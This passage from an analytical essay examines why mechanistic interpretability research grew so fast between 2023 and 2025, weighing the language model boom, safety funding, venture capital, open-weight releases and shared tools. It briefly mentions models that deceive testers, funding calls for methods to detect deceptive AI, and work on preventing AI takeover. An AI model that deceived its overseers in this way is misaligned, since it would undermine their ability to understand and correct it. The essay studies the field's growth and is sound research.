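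The subtraction treats the growth of language model research as a cause of interpretability's growth, and it could have been one in several ways. The simplest is that language models began to matter to more people. Khanbayov and Kurban point to medicine, legal reasoning and national security, where people need to know why a model gave a particular answer. A 2019 paper about the insides of a language model would have interested mainly other language researchers, but by 2025 doctors might be using the kind of model such a paper described.

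The models also did things that nobody could explain. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. Such a gap creates research problems regardless of what interpretability researchers have already done, because every new model that can solve mathematics problems or deceive a tester gives them something to explain.

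This had happened on a smaller scale a few years earlier. According to Barez and colleagues, the arrival of BERT and of the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, increased both the need for interpretability and the opportunity to do it. Transformers contain attention mechanisms, which control how much the model draws on each word while it processes another. Many researchers displayed these as pictures, and others then disputed whether the pictures explained anything. A separate body of work on what BERT had learned became known as BERTology. All of this came before mechanistic interpretability had much of a community in language research.

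The shared design affects productivity as well as interest. Language researchers used to study recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time, while vision researchers studied convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, so a tool built for one was of little use for the other. Transformers then spread from language into vision. CVPR, the vision conference, had no papers on large language models before 2020, but in 2025 it had about 70 on models that combine vision and language. A method that works on one transformer has a good chance of working on another, so the same research effort produces more. This raises A in the formula Y = A · R^β, so output per researcher could rise during the boom without increasing returns.

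Finally, the boom left many language researchers with fewer of their old problems to work on. The number of machine translation papers at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. The number of papers on several other tasks, such as correcting grammar or working out which words in a text refer to the same person, has also levelled off or fallen. Xia and colleagues found that by 2024, more than 60 per cent of papers at the main language conferences concerned large language models. A researcher who had spent years analysing how sentences work could apply much of that knowledge to analysing how a model processes them.

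### Where the newcomers came from

If people moved into interpretability because their old tasks had shrunk, many of the new researchers should have previously worked on translation, parsing and similar subjects. If they came because language models had become important, they could have any background, and some could have come straight from an undergraduate degree.

There is little direct evidence that researchers left translation for interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe language researchers who adopted the mechanistic label, but those researchers already worked on interpretability.

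The evidence that breakthroughs attract researchers is much better for AI in general. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) assigned 3.7 million computer scientists to AI, systems or theory for each year they published, based on where most of their papers fell. Of the 918,862 moves between these areas, 54 per cent were into AI. AI's size partly explains this, since it produced more than 55 per cent of computer science papers by 2025. But AI also gained more people than it lost in every year of the data, which its size alone wouldn't explain.

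The people most likely to move were mid-career and fairly well established. That doesn't fit easily with the remark, quoted by Saphra and Wiegreffe, that mechanistic interpretability most excites people who haven't yet started a doctorate. Either interpretability drew an unusual group, or the remark describes who is enthusiastic better than who publishes. The data from Lu and colleagues can't settle this, because they start in 1990 and treat AI as a single area, so a translation researcher who takes up interpretability doesn't count as having moved.

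Affiliations also hint at an outside boom. In the classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The safety organisations grew a great deal, but most of the additional papers came from people with no visible connection to them. The search for links would miss some connections, though, and the figures don't separate interpretability from other safety work.

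Khanbayov and Kurban have published the topics they assigned to each paper, so someone could produce a much better estimate with a few days' work. It would involve looking up who wrote the 100 mechanistic interpretability papers from 2025 and checking what each person published between 2020 and 2022. This would show how many changed subject, how many only relabelled their work and how many were new to research.

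### Whether interpretability should grow in proportion

Dividing 7.7 by 3.9 assumes that when language model research doubles, interpretability research would double too if nothing else changed. There is no law that says so. A more general version is

M = c · L^k

where M is the number of mechanistic interpretability papers, L is the number of language model papers, c is a constant and k measures how strongly interpretability responds to the boom. The remainder depends on k:

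| k | Growth expected from the boom, 2023–2025 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0-fold | 3.9 |
| 1.0 | 3.9-fold | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 7.8-fold | 0.98 |

With k at 1.5, the boom explains everything. With k at 0.5, it explains only a third of the rise on the logarithmic scale.

There are two reasons to expect k to be below 1. Most papers about language models apply them to a task or make them cheaper to run, and a tenth paper on translating legal documents doesn't raise a new question about how the model works internally. If one explanation covers many models, the number of explanations needed also grows more slowly than the number of papers using the models. Silva gives some support for this. Interpretability fell from 55.9 per cent of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 per cent in 2025, as safety research moved to language models and researchers turned to attacking chatbots, defending them and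 training them to behave. The 2020 share is based on only 34 papers, but the boom seems to have increased work directly on chatbots' behaviour more than it increased interpretability work.

The case for k above 1 is that the number of papers is a poor measure of how much the models matter. Between 2023 and 2025, language models gained users, abilities and commercial importance, and demand for explanations may have grown with these rather than with the number of papers. Interpretability was also very small in 2023, so if the boom caused even one in a hundred language model researchers to switch to it, the field would have grown enormously.

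Earlier years offer a rough check. The broad count of language model papers by Xia and colleagues can be set beside the interpretability preprints in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model papers | 1,105 | 1,595 | 2,027 | 3,854 | 7,109 |
| Interpretability preprints | 34 | 69 | 81 | 125 | 257 |
| Preprints per 1,000 language model papers | 31 | 43 | 40 | 32 | 36 |

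The counts come from different sources, so the size of the ratio means little, but the ratio changed little over time. Language model papers grew 6.4-fold in four years and interpretability preprints 7.6-fold, which puts k at about 1.1. Proportional growth was therefore a reasonable assumption up to 2024. This doesn't show that one caused the other, because two series that both rise steeply will often look proportional, and cheaper computing or an influx of students could have driven both.

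On the language model boom, Khanbayov and Kurban write that mechanistic interpretability is "sustained by that wave rather than being part of it", meaning that larger and more important models create a lasting demand for explanations. Retrieval-augmented generation is a way of using language models and might fade if something replaced them, but people would still want to understand whatever came next. They therefore expect a flatter and longer rise for interpretability, to perhaps 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, which would still be three- to fivefold growth in two years.

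If they are right, the boom is a large outside cause. But they offer this view as an interpretation and don't test it. When they discuss the growth in the total number of papers, they say that "causal attribution lies beyond the scope" of their analysis, and the same limit applies to their explanation for this topic. So far, the growth of mechanistic interpretability also looks much like that of the topics they consider part of the wave.

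The timing of the remainder is more informative than its size, because most of it appears to come from 2025. Language model papers at the five conferences grew 3.9-fold in two years, so they roughly doubled each year if the growth was even. Mechanistic interpretability papers also doubled in 2024, from 13 to 27, and then nearly quadrupled in 2025. Assuming even growth in language model papers, the remainder is about 1.05 for 2024 and 1.9 for 2025. Counts this small make the split uncertain, but the preprints show the same pattern, with 1.04 and 1.3. Researchers wrote most of the 2025 conference papers between mid-2024 and May 2025, so any explanation of the remainder has to involve something that was already attracting people to the field, or making them more productive, by then.

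## Checking whether money came before the growth

New grants and salaries could have enlarged the field by drawing in people who would otherwise have done something else, without making any researcher more productive. If they did, the money should have come before the papers. Some of it did, but the largest known sums for interpretability came too late to explain the jump in papers in 2025, and most AI safety papers have no visible link to a safety funder or organisation.

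### Who paid for the research

Safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, more often than any other philanthropic funder. In October 2021 it asked for proposals on making AI systems try to do what their designers intend, offering up to $1 million per proposal over up to two years. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021) lists interpretability as one of four research directions. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* dates the awards to April 2022, and the funder later reported that they totaled $15.7 million.

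Five of the recipients worked on interpretability. If each stayed within the limit, together they received at most $5 million, enough to pay about 17 researchers $150,000 a year for two years. That is little money for an AI company, but a lot for a field that had only a handful of researchers in 2020.

Grants for interpretability alone are hard to find in Open Philanthropy's records. One is the $737,000 it gave a group led by Atticus Geiger for research, course materials and a mentoring programme. Most of its money went to AI safety more generally. A 2024 forum post, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, sorted the foundation's technical safety grants, mostly by their names. Excluding grants for evaluations, which test what models can do, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

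These totals probably leave out some money for training researchers. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* records $2.4 million for the MATS fellowship programme in May 2024, under a different heading from the one searched for the forum post.

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy tried to spend much more. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Seven of these concerned "model transparency", so an even split would have given them about $13 million. The call also pointed applicants to grant schemes run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, but none was specifically for interpretability. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026) was specifically for interpretability, and offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models.

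AI companies may have spent more than any of these funders, but they don't publish what their interpretability teams cost. A company employing 20 researchers at $500,000 each per year, including computing, would spend $10 million a year, about as much as Open Philanthropy's projected 2024 grants for all technical safety work other than evaluations.

Venture capital came last. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting and changing models, raised $50 million in a round that included Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Pillsbury (2025), the law firm that advised Goodfire, announced the deal on 22 April 2025. In February 2026, investors added $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Torrence, reporting for Bloomberg, put the company's total funding at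 $209 million, which leaves about $9 million from before April 2025.

Later that year OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. Goodfire turned the offer down, but its researchers now work inside OpenAI. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards.

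In the table, "I" marks money for interpretability alone and "S" marks money for AI safety in general. An entry without a sum shows only that the funding existed. The last column repeats the preprint count from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

| Year | Philanthropy | Company teams | Government and other research funders | Venture capital | Preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | | OpenAI's Circuits researchers (I) | | | 34 |
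| 2021 | Open Philanthropy's call opens in October (S) | Anthropic's team turns to language models (I) | | | 69 |
| 2022 | $62.1M (S), presumably including the $15.7M from the 2021 call | Anthropic (I) | | | 81 |
| 2023 | $43.4M (S) | Anthropic (I) | | | 125 |
| 2024 | $10.8M, projected (S); $2.4M for MATS (S) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind (I) | | About $9M for Goodfire by early 2025 (I) | 257 |
| 2025 | Call for about $40M (S) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind (I) | UK AI Security Institute schemes (S) | $50M for Goodfire in April (I) | 657 |
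| 2026 | | Anthropic, Google DeepMind (I); Goodfire's work inside OpenAI (I) | Schmidt Sciences call, up to $1M per project (I) | $150M for Goodfire in February (I) | |

### What moved first

Company money came before the growth. OpenAI employed the Circuits researchers in 2020, and Anthropic had its own interpretability team by 2021. Preprints doubled in 2021, when Open Philanthropy had only just opened its call for proposals.

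The timing of the foundation's grants fits the growth in preprints over the next few years fairly well if papers appear a year or two after the money. Grants peaked in 2022, when the number of preprints barely rose, and preprints then grew 1.5-fold in 2023 and 2.1-fold in 2024.

The pattern of grants doesn't match the growth in preprints, which was fastest in 2025. The foundation's technical safety grants fell by 83 per cent between 2022 and 2024, while preprints rose 5.3-fold a year later, between 2023 and 2025. Some of the fall is due to bookkeeping, because the foundation records a grant when it awards it, but the recipient spends it over several years. If recipients spent half of each grant in the year of the award and half in the next, spending still halved, from about $53 million in 2023 to about $27 million in 2024, while preprints doubled.

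The newer money came too late to pay for much of the work in the 2025 conference papers. Researchers had submitted most of those papers by May. Open Philanthropy accepted applications for its $40 million call until 15 April, and Goodfire's $50 million round followed a week later. Both may have helped pay for preprints from the second half of the year.

Funding for interpretability in particular could still have held steady or risen. The $62.1 million covers all technical safety work except evaluations, and interpretability's share might have been only a few million dollars. That amount could have stayed steady in 2024 while grants for other work fell. Company budgets could also have grown enough to make up for the drop in grants, and the published figures wouldn't show it.

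### Why the order isn't enough

Money can come before growth without causing it, because funders try to predict which fields will grow. When Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making AI systems understandable and steerable. Open Philanthropy was also betting on future results in its 2025 call. It described the real-world uses of interpretability as limited so far, and noted that researchers had found few cases where looking inside a model worked better than methods that don't.

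Growth can also bring in money. Goodfire told investors that its researchers had written three of the field's most-cited papers, and it had recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During OpenAI's talks with the company, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Even the 2021 call depended partly on earlier work, since Olah, who had led the Circuits articles, wrote its section on interpretability.

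These are examples of feedback, but they don't show increasing returns. A few talented people could have attracted the same investors with papers that would have been excellent whatever the size of the field.

The language model boom may also have caused both the funding and the papers. Investors who had seen ChatGPT's success had more reason to back a company that explains language models. Philanthropy also increasingly depends on the boom. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Subtracting the effect of the boom and then the full effect of funding would therefore subtract some of the same growth twice.

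A change in funding is most informative when its cause is unrelated to the field's prospects. The fall in Open Philanthropy's grants comes fairly close. Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, attributed the fall to having too few staff to assess proposals. If this was the main reason, the fall wasn't a judgement on the research, and the continued rise in papers suggests that the field didn't depend heavily on these grants. But Favaloro was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding, which would mean that good proposals were scarce too.

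Open Philanthropy could run a much better test with its own files by comparing applicants who narrowly won a grant in 2022 or 2025 with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have had similar prospects, so a large difference in how many interpretability papers they later wrote would probably be due to the money. If both groups wrote a similar number, the grants mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway.

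### Papers with no link to a safety funder

The 2026 classification of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers allows a different check. It includes a search of each safety paper's first page and acknowledgments for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real affiliation or acknowledgment, or only a passing mention.

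| Safety papers | 2019 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a link | 5 | 150 | 145 |
| Without a link | 4 | 804 | 800 |
| Total | 9 | 954 | 945 |

About 85 per cent of the increase came from papers without a link. Subtraction is enough to calculate this share, without logarithms, because the two groups add up to the total. The small number of papers in 2019 hardly affects the result, since 84 per cent of the 2026 papers also had no link. Papers with a link rose 30-fold, but if only those papers had increased, the 2026 total would have been 154 instead of 954.

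Over all eight years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a link. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5 per cent of all the safety papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants and is also part of effective altruism, appears in 10. These figures understate how many papers the two funders' money supported, because a MATS fellow may thank MATS without mentioning the foundation that helped pay for it. MATS led 48 papers, more than any other organisation on the list.

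The count of linked papers is a lower bound because it misses an estimated 10 per cent of affiliations, for instance when a mentor's name appears only deep in an appendix. Correcting for this lowers unlinked papers' share of the increase from 85 to 83 per cent. For that share to fall to half, there would have to be about 477 linked papers in 2026, more than three times the number found.

A paper without a link may still have been well funded, because a professor's salary or a national science agency's grant counts as a link only if the organisation is on the list. So the check is evidence against the idea that safety funders paid directly for most of the growth, but it can't rule out a larger flow of ordinary research money. If universities and science agencies moved money towards AI after ChatGPT, that shift would be part of the language model boom.

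The check also covers all AI safety research. The share of papers with a link is probably higher in interpretability, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have well-known interpretability teams and MATS trains people for this work. But even if interpretability papers were twice as likely to have a link in 2026, 69 per cent would still have none. The data and code are public, including each paper's subject and the results of the search for organisations, so the calculation could be repeated for the 657 interpretability papers alone. That would be far better than assuming a ratio.

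The classification also leaves out reports companies publish on their own websites, and adding them would raise the share of research with a link.

### How early grants could have helped later authors

Defenders of the funding explanation can reply that early grants mattered more than acknowledgments show. A doctoral student paid from the 2022 awards might have gone on to supervise students who have never dealt with a safety funder. A researcher who uses free software or course materials may not know who paid for them. The grant to Geiger's group, for example, covered teaching and mentoring as well as research.

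It is plausible that a grant supported a researcher whose tools or teaching made many others more productive, which would also explain why papers kept increasing after the grants fell. But this effect could push β above 1, so the explanation is compatible with increasing returns. The grant would have started the process, and the researchers' effect on one another would have produced most of the growth. Funding is a separate explanation only if the money worked mainly by paying for more researchers.

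The reply can be tested with a sample of the 804 papers without a link. Someone could check whether each paper had an author who had earlier held a safety grant or fellowship, and whether its experiments relied on software that a safety funder had paid for. The sample should be compared with papers on other AI topics, because many researchers now use the same free tools and some former fellows have moved to other subjects. If the safety papers had no more of these connections than the others, early grants probably did little to bring their authors in.

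### Whether companies pay for better products

Companies might fund interpretability for commercial reasons rather than for safety. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 forum post by plex, compares the research to the American space programme, which took up 4.4 per cent of the federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the Moon requires much of the same technology as hitting a Soviet city with one. Plex argues that researchers who think they are making AI safer may similarly be giving companies tools to find inefficiencies in their models and build better ones.

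The post's main example is Hyena, a network design meant to handle long inputs with less computation than existing models. Its designers drew on tests from mechanistic interpretability. This shows that the research can help people design models, but not that companies fund it for that reason. plex needs both claims to explain the growth. In a later review of the post, plex still mostly stood by its main point but acknowledged commenters' other explanations, including that the work trains people for ordinary machine learning jobs and that companies find it easy to evaluate.

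One commenter doubted that interpretability's commercial value brings it much extra funding. The commenter guessed that direct commercial benefits account for less than half of the funding for company staff who work on preventing an AI takeover, citing only personal experience and the kind of work those staff do. Even if the share were half, and companies would cut spending by that amount without the commercial benefits, those benefits would only have doubled the size of the teams.

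Anthropic's early behaviour also fits poorly with a purely commercial motive. A company that expected large product gains from a method would have a reason to keep it secret, yet Anthropic published its work on induction heads and sparse autoencoders. This is weak evidence, because publishing helps a company recruit researchers and improve its reputation.

The commercial motive is much clearer for Goodfire. It reports using interpretability to halve the rate at which a language model made things up, and to identify a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. It works with Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, and its investors presumably expect a return. But they invested most of their money after the field had already grown, so their motives are weak evidence of why companies were paying for interpretability in 2021.

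OpenAI could have both safety and commercial reasons to pay for Goodfire's work inside the company, and these motives are hard to separate. Goodfire's main tasks are monitoring and debugging training runs and keeping models aligned with their developers' intentions. OpenAI's researchers will use the findings to make safety improvements, but easier debugging can also help a company build better products. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

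## Checking what open model weights made possible

Interpretability researchers need models to study as well as funding. Those outside the big AI companies mostly relied on models with published weights, and without them the field would probably have stayed small. But language researchers had open models for years before the growth sped up, so the weights seem to have permitted the growth more than they caused it. Anyone measuring the effect of open weights also has to separate it from the effect of the free tools that interpretability researchers built for one another, since those tools are one way a larger field could make each member more productive.

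### What a paid interface leaves out

Customers of a commercial language model send it text through an online interface and get text back. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that these interfaces don't provide activations or gradients. Gradients measure how a small change to a number inside the model would affect its output. Customers can still test how the model behaves, but Barez and colleagues note that researchers must be able to read and change the activations to find the mechanism behind that behaviour.

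Activation patching, one of the field's standard methods, shows how much access this takes. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a study of how GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, works out who receives a drink in a sentence about two people. A basic version of the experiment goes like this:

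1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the right word is "John".
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations at every layer and every word.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt and measure how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John".
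4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one, and let the model finish.
5. Measure the preference again, then repeat the last two steps for every other layer and word.

A study of how models count letters, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), scores each patch by how much of the lost performance it restores:

restored share = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

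Here Δ is the model's preference for the clean prompt's answer. If Δ is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1.5 after the patch, the patch has restored 75 per cent of the difference. The patched activation probably carries much of the information about who gave the drink.

Researchers can also copy corrupted activations into the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), this shows which activations the model needs to maintain a behaviour, while copying clean activations into the corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore it. The GPT-2 study used a more selective variant that follows particular connections, and found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between words, mattered for the task.

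Some paid interfaces report the probabilities of likely next words, which might be enough for step 3, but steps 2 and 4 are impossible without access to the inside of the model. Patching each word of a 13-word prompt at each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers also takes 156 runs for a single pair of prompts, so a small model that runs on cheap hardware has a big practical advantage.

Researchers can also get this access without open weights. Employees can study their company's closed models, and anyone can train a small model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built a service, NDIF, that hosts large open models and lets researchers read and change the models' activations remotely. A company could offer the same for a closed model without publishing the weights. But for most outsiders who wanted to study a capable model, downloading one was the practical option.

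### The releases beside the paper counts

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first withheld the largest version, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It didn't publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Other developers published theirs in the meantime. The table lists the main releases alongside the preprint count from *A Genealogy of AI Safety*.

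| Year | Main open-weight language models | Interpretability preprints | Compared with the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT (Google) | | |
| 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI), T5 (Google) | | |
| 2020 | OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed | 34 | |
| 2021 | GPT-J (EleutherAI, a non-profit group) | 69 | 2.0 times |
| 2022 | OPT (Meta), BLOOM (an international research project) | 81 | 1.2 times |
| 2023 | Pythia (EleutherAI), LLaMA and Llama 2 (Meta), Qwen (Alibaba) | 125 | 1.5 times |
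| 2024 | Gemma and Gemma 2 (Google), Llama 3 (Meta), Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 257 | 2.1 times |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), Gemma 3 (Google), gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 657 | 2.6 times |
| 2026 | Inkling (Thinking Machines) | | |

The 2026 entry comes from Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), which also offers computing credits for safety research on open-weight models.

The timing fits the idea that open weights helped. If papers appear about a year after a release, Pythia and the first two Llama models came out at the right time to contribute to the doubling in 2024, and the 2024 releases came out at the right time to contribute to the faster growth in 2025. But this is weak evidence, because developers have released major open models every year since 2021, so a jump in any later year would have followed one. The releases were also part of the language model boom, which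 could have increased the number of interpretability papers in other ways.

Between 2024 and 2025, papers on retrieval-augmented generation and on language model agents both grew somewhat faster than papers on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers can do much of the work on those two topics through a paid interface, without access to model weights. If open weights had been the main reason interpretability grew, the field should probably have outgrown both topics. However, Khanbayov and Kurban picked all three topics for their fast growth.

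The best evidence on the effect of a single release comes from *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), which studied what happened after Meta made LLaMA available to researchers on 24 February 2023. It compared about 6,400 language model researchers with about 4,800 programmers on projects unrelated to AI, counting their weekly contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers' activity rose by 40 to 140 per cent relative to the other programmers, depending on the method and the period.

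The rise may not all be due to LLaMA. The researchers' activity was already growing faster before the release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks later. Habibi still found an increase, though a smaller one, after limiting the comparison to the 17 days after LLaMA's release. But programmers outside AI are a poor guide to what language model researchers would have done without LLaMA, since ChatGPT had come out only three months earlier. All the researchers in the comparison were already active before the release, so the estimate doesn't cover newcomers.

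### Which models researchers studied

If better open models drove the growth, researchers should have moved to them quickly. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues checked which models appeared in papers cited by a 2024 survey of interpretability. They started with 411 citations and removed papers that had no experiments, dated from before 2019, or studied only closed models, custom models or models other than transformers, which left 184. The count can't show what share of the field uses open models, because they removed the papers that used none.

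For each paper, they recorded the largest open model it studied and that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied no model that scored above 40 per cent. The models studied also fell further behind new releases in size. In 2019 and 2020, the median model released was 2.7 times as large as the median model studied, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

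Hardware explains part of this gap. Publishing a huge model changed little for most of the field, because running one with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of memory on graphics processors, spread over several machines. The researcher then has to make the experiment work across all of them.

The survey by Rai and colleagues lists seven circuits as examples, without trying to be complete. Researchers found four of them in GPT-2 Small, two in tiny models trained for the purpose, one in the smallest Pythia model and one in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. (One circuit is counted twice because it turned up in both a tiny model and GPT-2 Small.) None came from a closed commercial model. Elsewhere the survey mentions a circuit in Chinchilla, a closed model with 70 billion parameters, but the people who found it worked at DeepMind, which had trained the model.

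GPT-2 Small was still a standard choice in 2025. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses it alongside small versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, partly because of its prominence in the field.

So researchers could have done a good deal of this work with a model from 2019, which counts against the newer releases as a cause. But the evidence has gaps. A low MMLU score doesn't mean that a model was old, since the smallest LLaMA model also scores below 40 per cent. The count of 184 papers ends in 2024, before the fastest growth.

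How much the newer models added depends partly on whether findings carry over from one model to another, because a release creates more new work when fewer earlier findings apply to it. Rai and colleagues cite a study that trained several GPT-2 models from different random starting points and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons recurred across them. Later studies using sparse autoencoders found much more similarity between models.

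### Whether the weights caused the growth

Language researchers could inspect BERT from 2018 and GPT-2 from 2019. They also had a popular workshop and well-developed methods, yet *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only 34 interpretability preprints for 2020. Open weights weren't enough to produce a large field.

Some researchers didn't need open weights. Anthropic's team did much of its best-known work on the company's own models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, whose weights Anthropic has never published. But only employees could work with those weights. Outsiders could read the results and perhaps try the method on an open model, but they couldn't check the original finding or build on it directly.

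The boom gave people a reason to do interpretability research, but outsiders needed open weights to do it on capable models. If no developer had released the weights of a language model after GPT-2, outsiders could have kept studying GPT-2, but they couldn't have looked inside a model that could follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. ChatGPT would still have made people curious about how such models work, but most of them would probably have tested the models' behaviour from outside.

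When growth depends on two causes together, there is no single correct way to divide it between them. There is also a risk of subtracting the same growth twice, because many language model papers must have relied on open weights too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of 21 million scientific articles, finds that open-weight models account for 44.0 per cent of papers in 2026 that used a single family of models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) finds that 78 per cent of models adopted across science since 2019 were open, though that figure includes vision models.

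Subtracting the growth of language model papers therefore already removes part of the effect of open weights. The only part left to subtract is the extra help interpretability got because it depends on weights more than other language model research does. The published counts don't show how large that extra help was.

### What happened when research mice became easier to obtain

Genetics provides a much cleaner test of the effects of access. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mice. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch off a gene in one organ, and Oncomice carry added genes that make them prone to cancer. To use either kind legally, academics had to report their progress to DuPont every year, accept limits on sharing the mice and promise DuPont a share of revenue from any commercial product.

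In July 1998 and July 1999, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that removed most of these restrictions for academics. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier of research mice, also began distributing Cre-lox mice. Scientists had been asking for this for years, but they couldn't have predicted when the change would happen or how extensive it would be.

A scientist who works with an engineered mouse normally cites the article that first described it, so *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) tracked citations to 2,223 such articles until 2006. The agreements covered 212 of the 2,638 mice in these articles. The rest were of kinds that academics could already use freely, so their citations show what would probably have happened without the agreements. The study compared the change in citations for the two groups, which controlled for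 lasting differences between articles and for the general growth of mouse genetics.

| Yearly citations to the newly accessible mice | Change relative to the other mice |
|---|---|
| All citations | +21% |
| All citations, up to 2003 | +15% |
| All citations, 2004 to 2006 | +32% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +25% (Cre-lox), +22% (Oncomice) |
| From institutions that had not cited it before | +20% |
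| With keywords new to research on that mouse | +25% |
| With only familiar keywords | No significant change |

These estimates come from a 2008 draft. The published version, *Of Mice and Academics* (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016), also concludes that easier access brought in new researchers and more varied research. It adds that scientists didn't create fewer new mice as a result.

The effect also depended on the kind of barrier. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and after the agreement their citations in basic research journals rose by 78 per cent. Scientists could already get Oncomice but risked legal trouble if they used them commercially, and the increase for those mice came in applied research, at 56 per cent. Closed language models are more like Cre-lox mice, because outsiders cannot look inside them.

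The study makes it plausible that open weights brought new people into interpretability and led them to try different things. But an effect of this size, an increase of 21 to 32 per cent, would account for only 11 to 17 per cent of the 5.3-fold rise in preprints between 2023 and 2025, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The effect of open weights could have been larger than the effect in the mouse study, because thousands of people can copy a model at almost no cost, whereas each mouse has to be bred and shipped. It could also have been smaller, because interpretability researchers already had older open models. The mouse study also measures the use of particular mice rather than the size of the field, so a scientist who switched from one mouse to another would raise the estimate without making the field any larger.

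The effect also roughly doubled over time. Murray and colleagues attribute this to feedback, in which the first wave of new work drew attention to the mice and led to more research. An outside cause can start growth that then sustains itself, so subtracting the whole long-run effect of open weights could also remove some of the growth due to increasing returns.

### Released weights and the field's own tools

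Habibi argues that companies publish models when they have many products that outsiders' improvements could benefit, and cites Meta's plan to build generative AI into all its products. He also finds that developers are less likely to publish a model the further it is ahead of the best open one. Meta didn't publish LLaMA to help interpretability researchers, and neither of these reasons depends on how many people do interpretability research. Weights released for such reasons are therefore an outside cause of the field's growth.

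Interpretability researchers have also produced many free tools for one another. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom published in 2022, is software for reading and changing activations. In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma 2, so other researchers don't have to pay to train their own. Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up features and see which texts activate them. NNsight, the software behind NDIF, cuts the code for changing three neurons from six lines to three.

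These tools are one source of increasing returns, because they save more work in a larger field. Suppose a tool takes 12 months of work to build and saves each team two months. The field loses two months overall if it has five teams, but gains 88 months if it has 50. A larger field also has more people who can build tools and more reason to build them.

Removing the effect of tools along with that of weights would therefore remove part of the effect the calculation is meant to find. Suppose that weights raised the number of papers 1.2-fold and tools 1.25-fold, for a combined 1.5-fold increase. Conference papers grew 1.95-fold after allowing for the boom. Dividing by 1.2 leaves about 1.6-fold growth for other explanations, including increasing returns, while dividing by 1.5 leaves only 1.3-fold.

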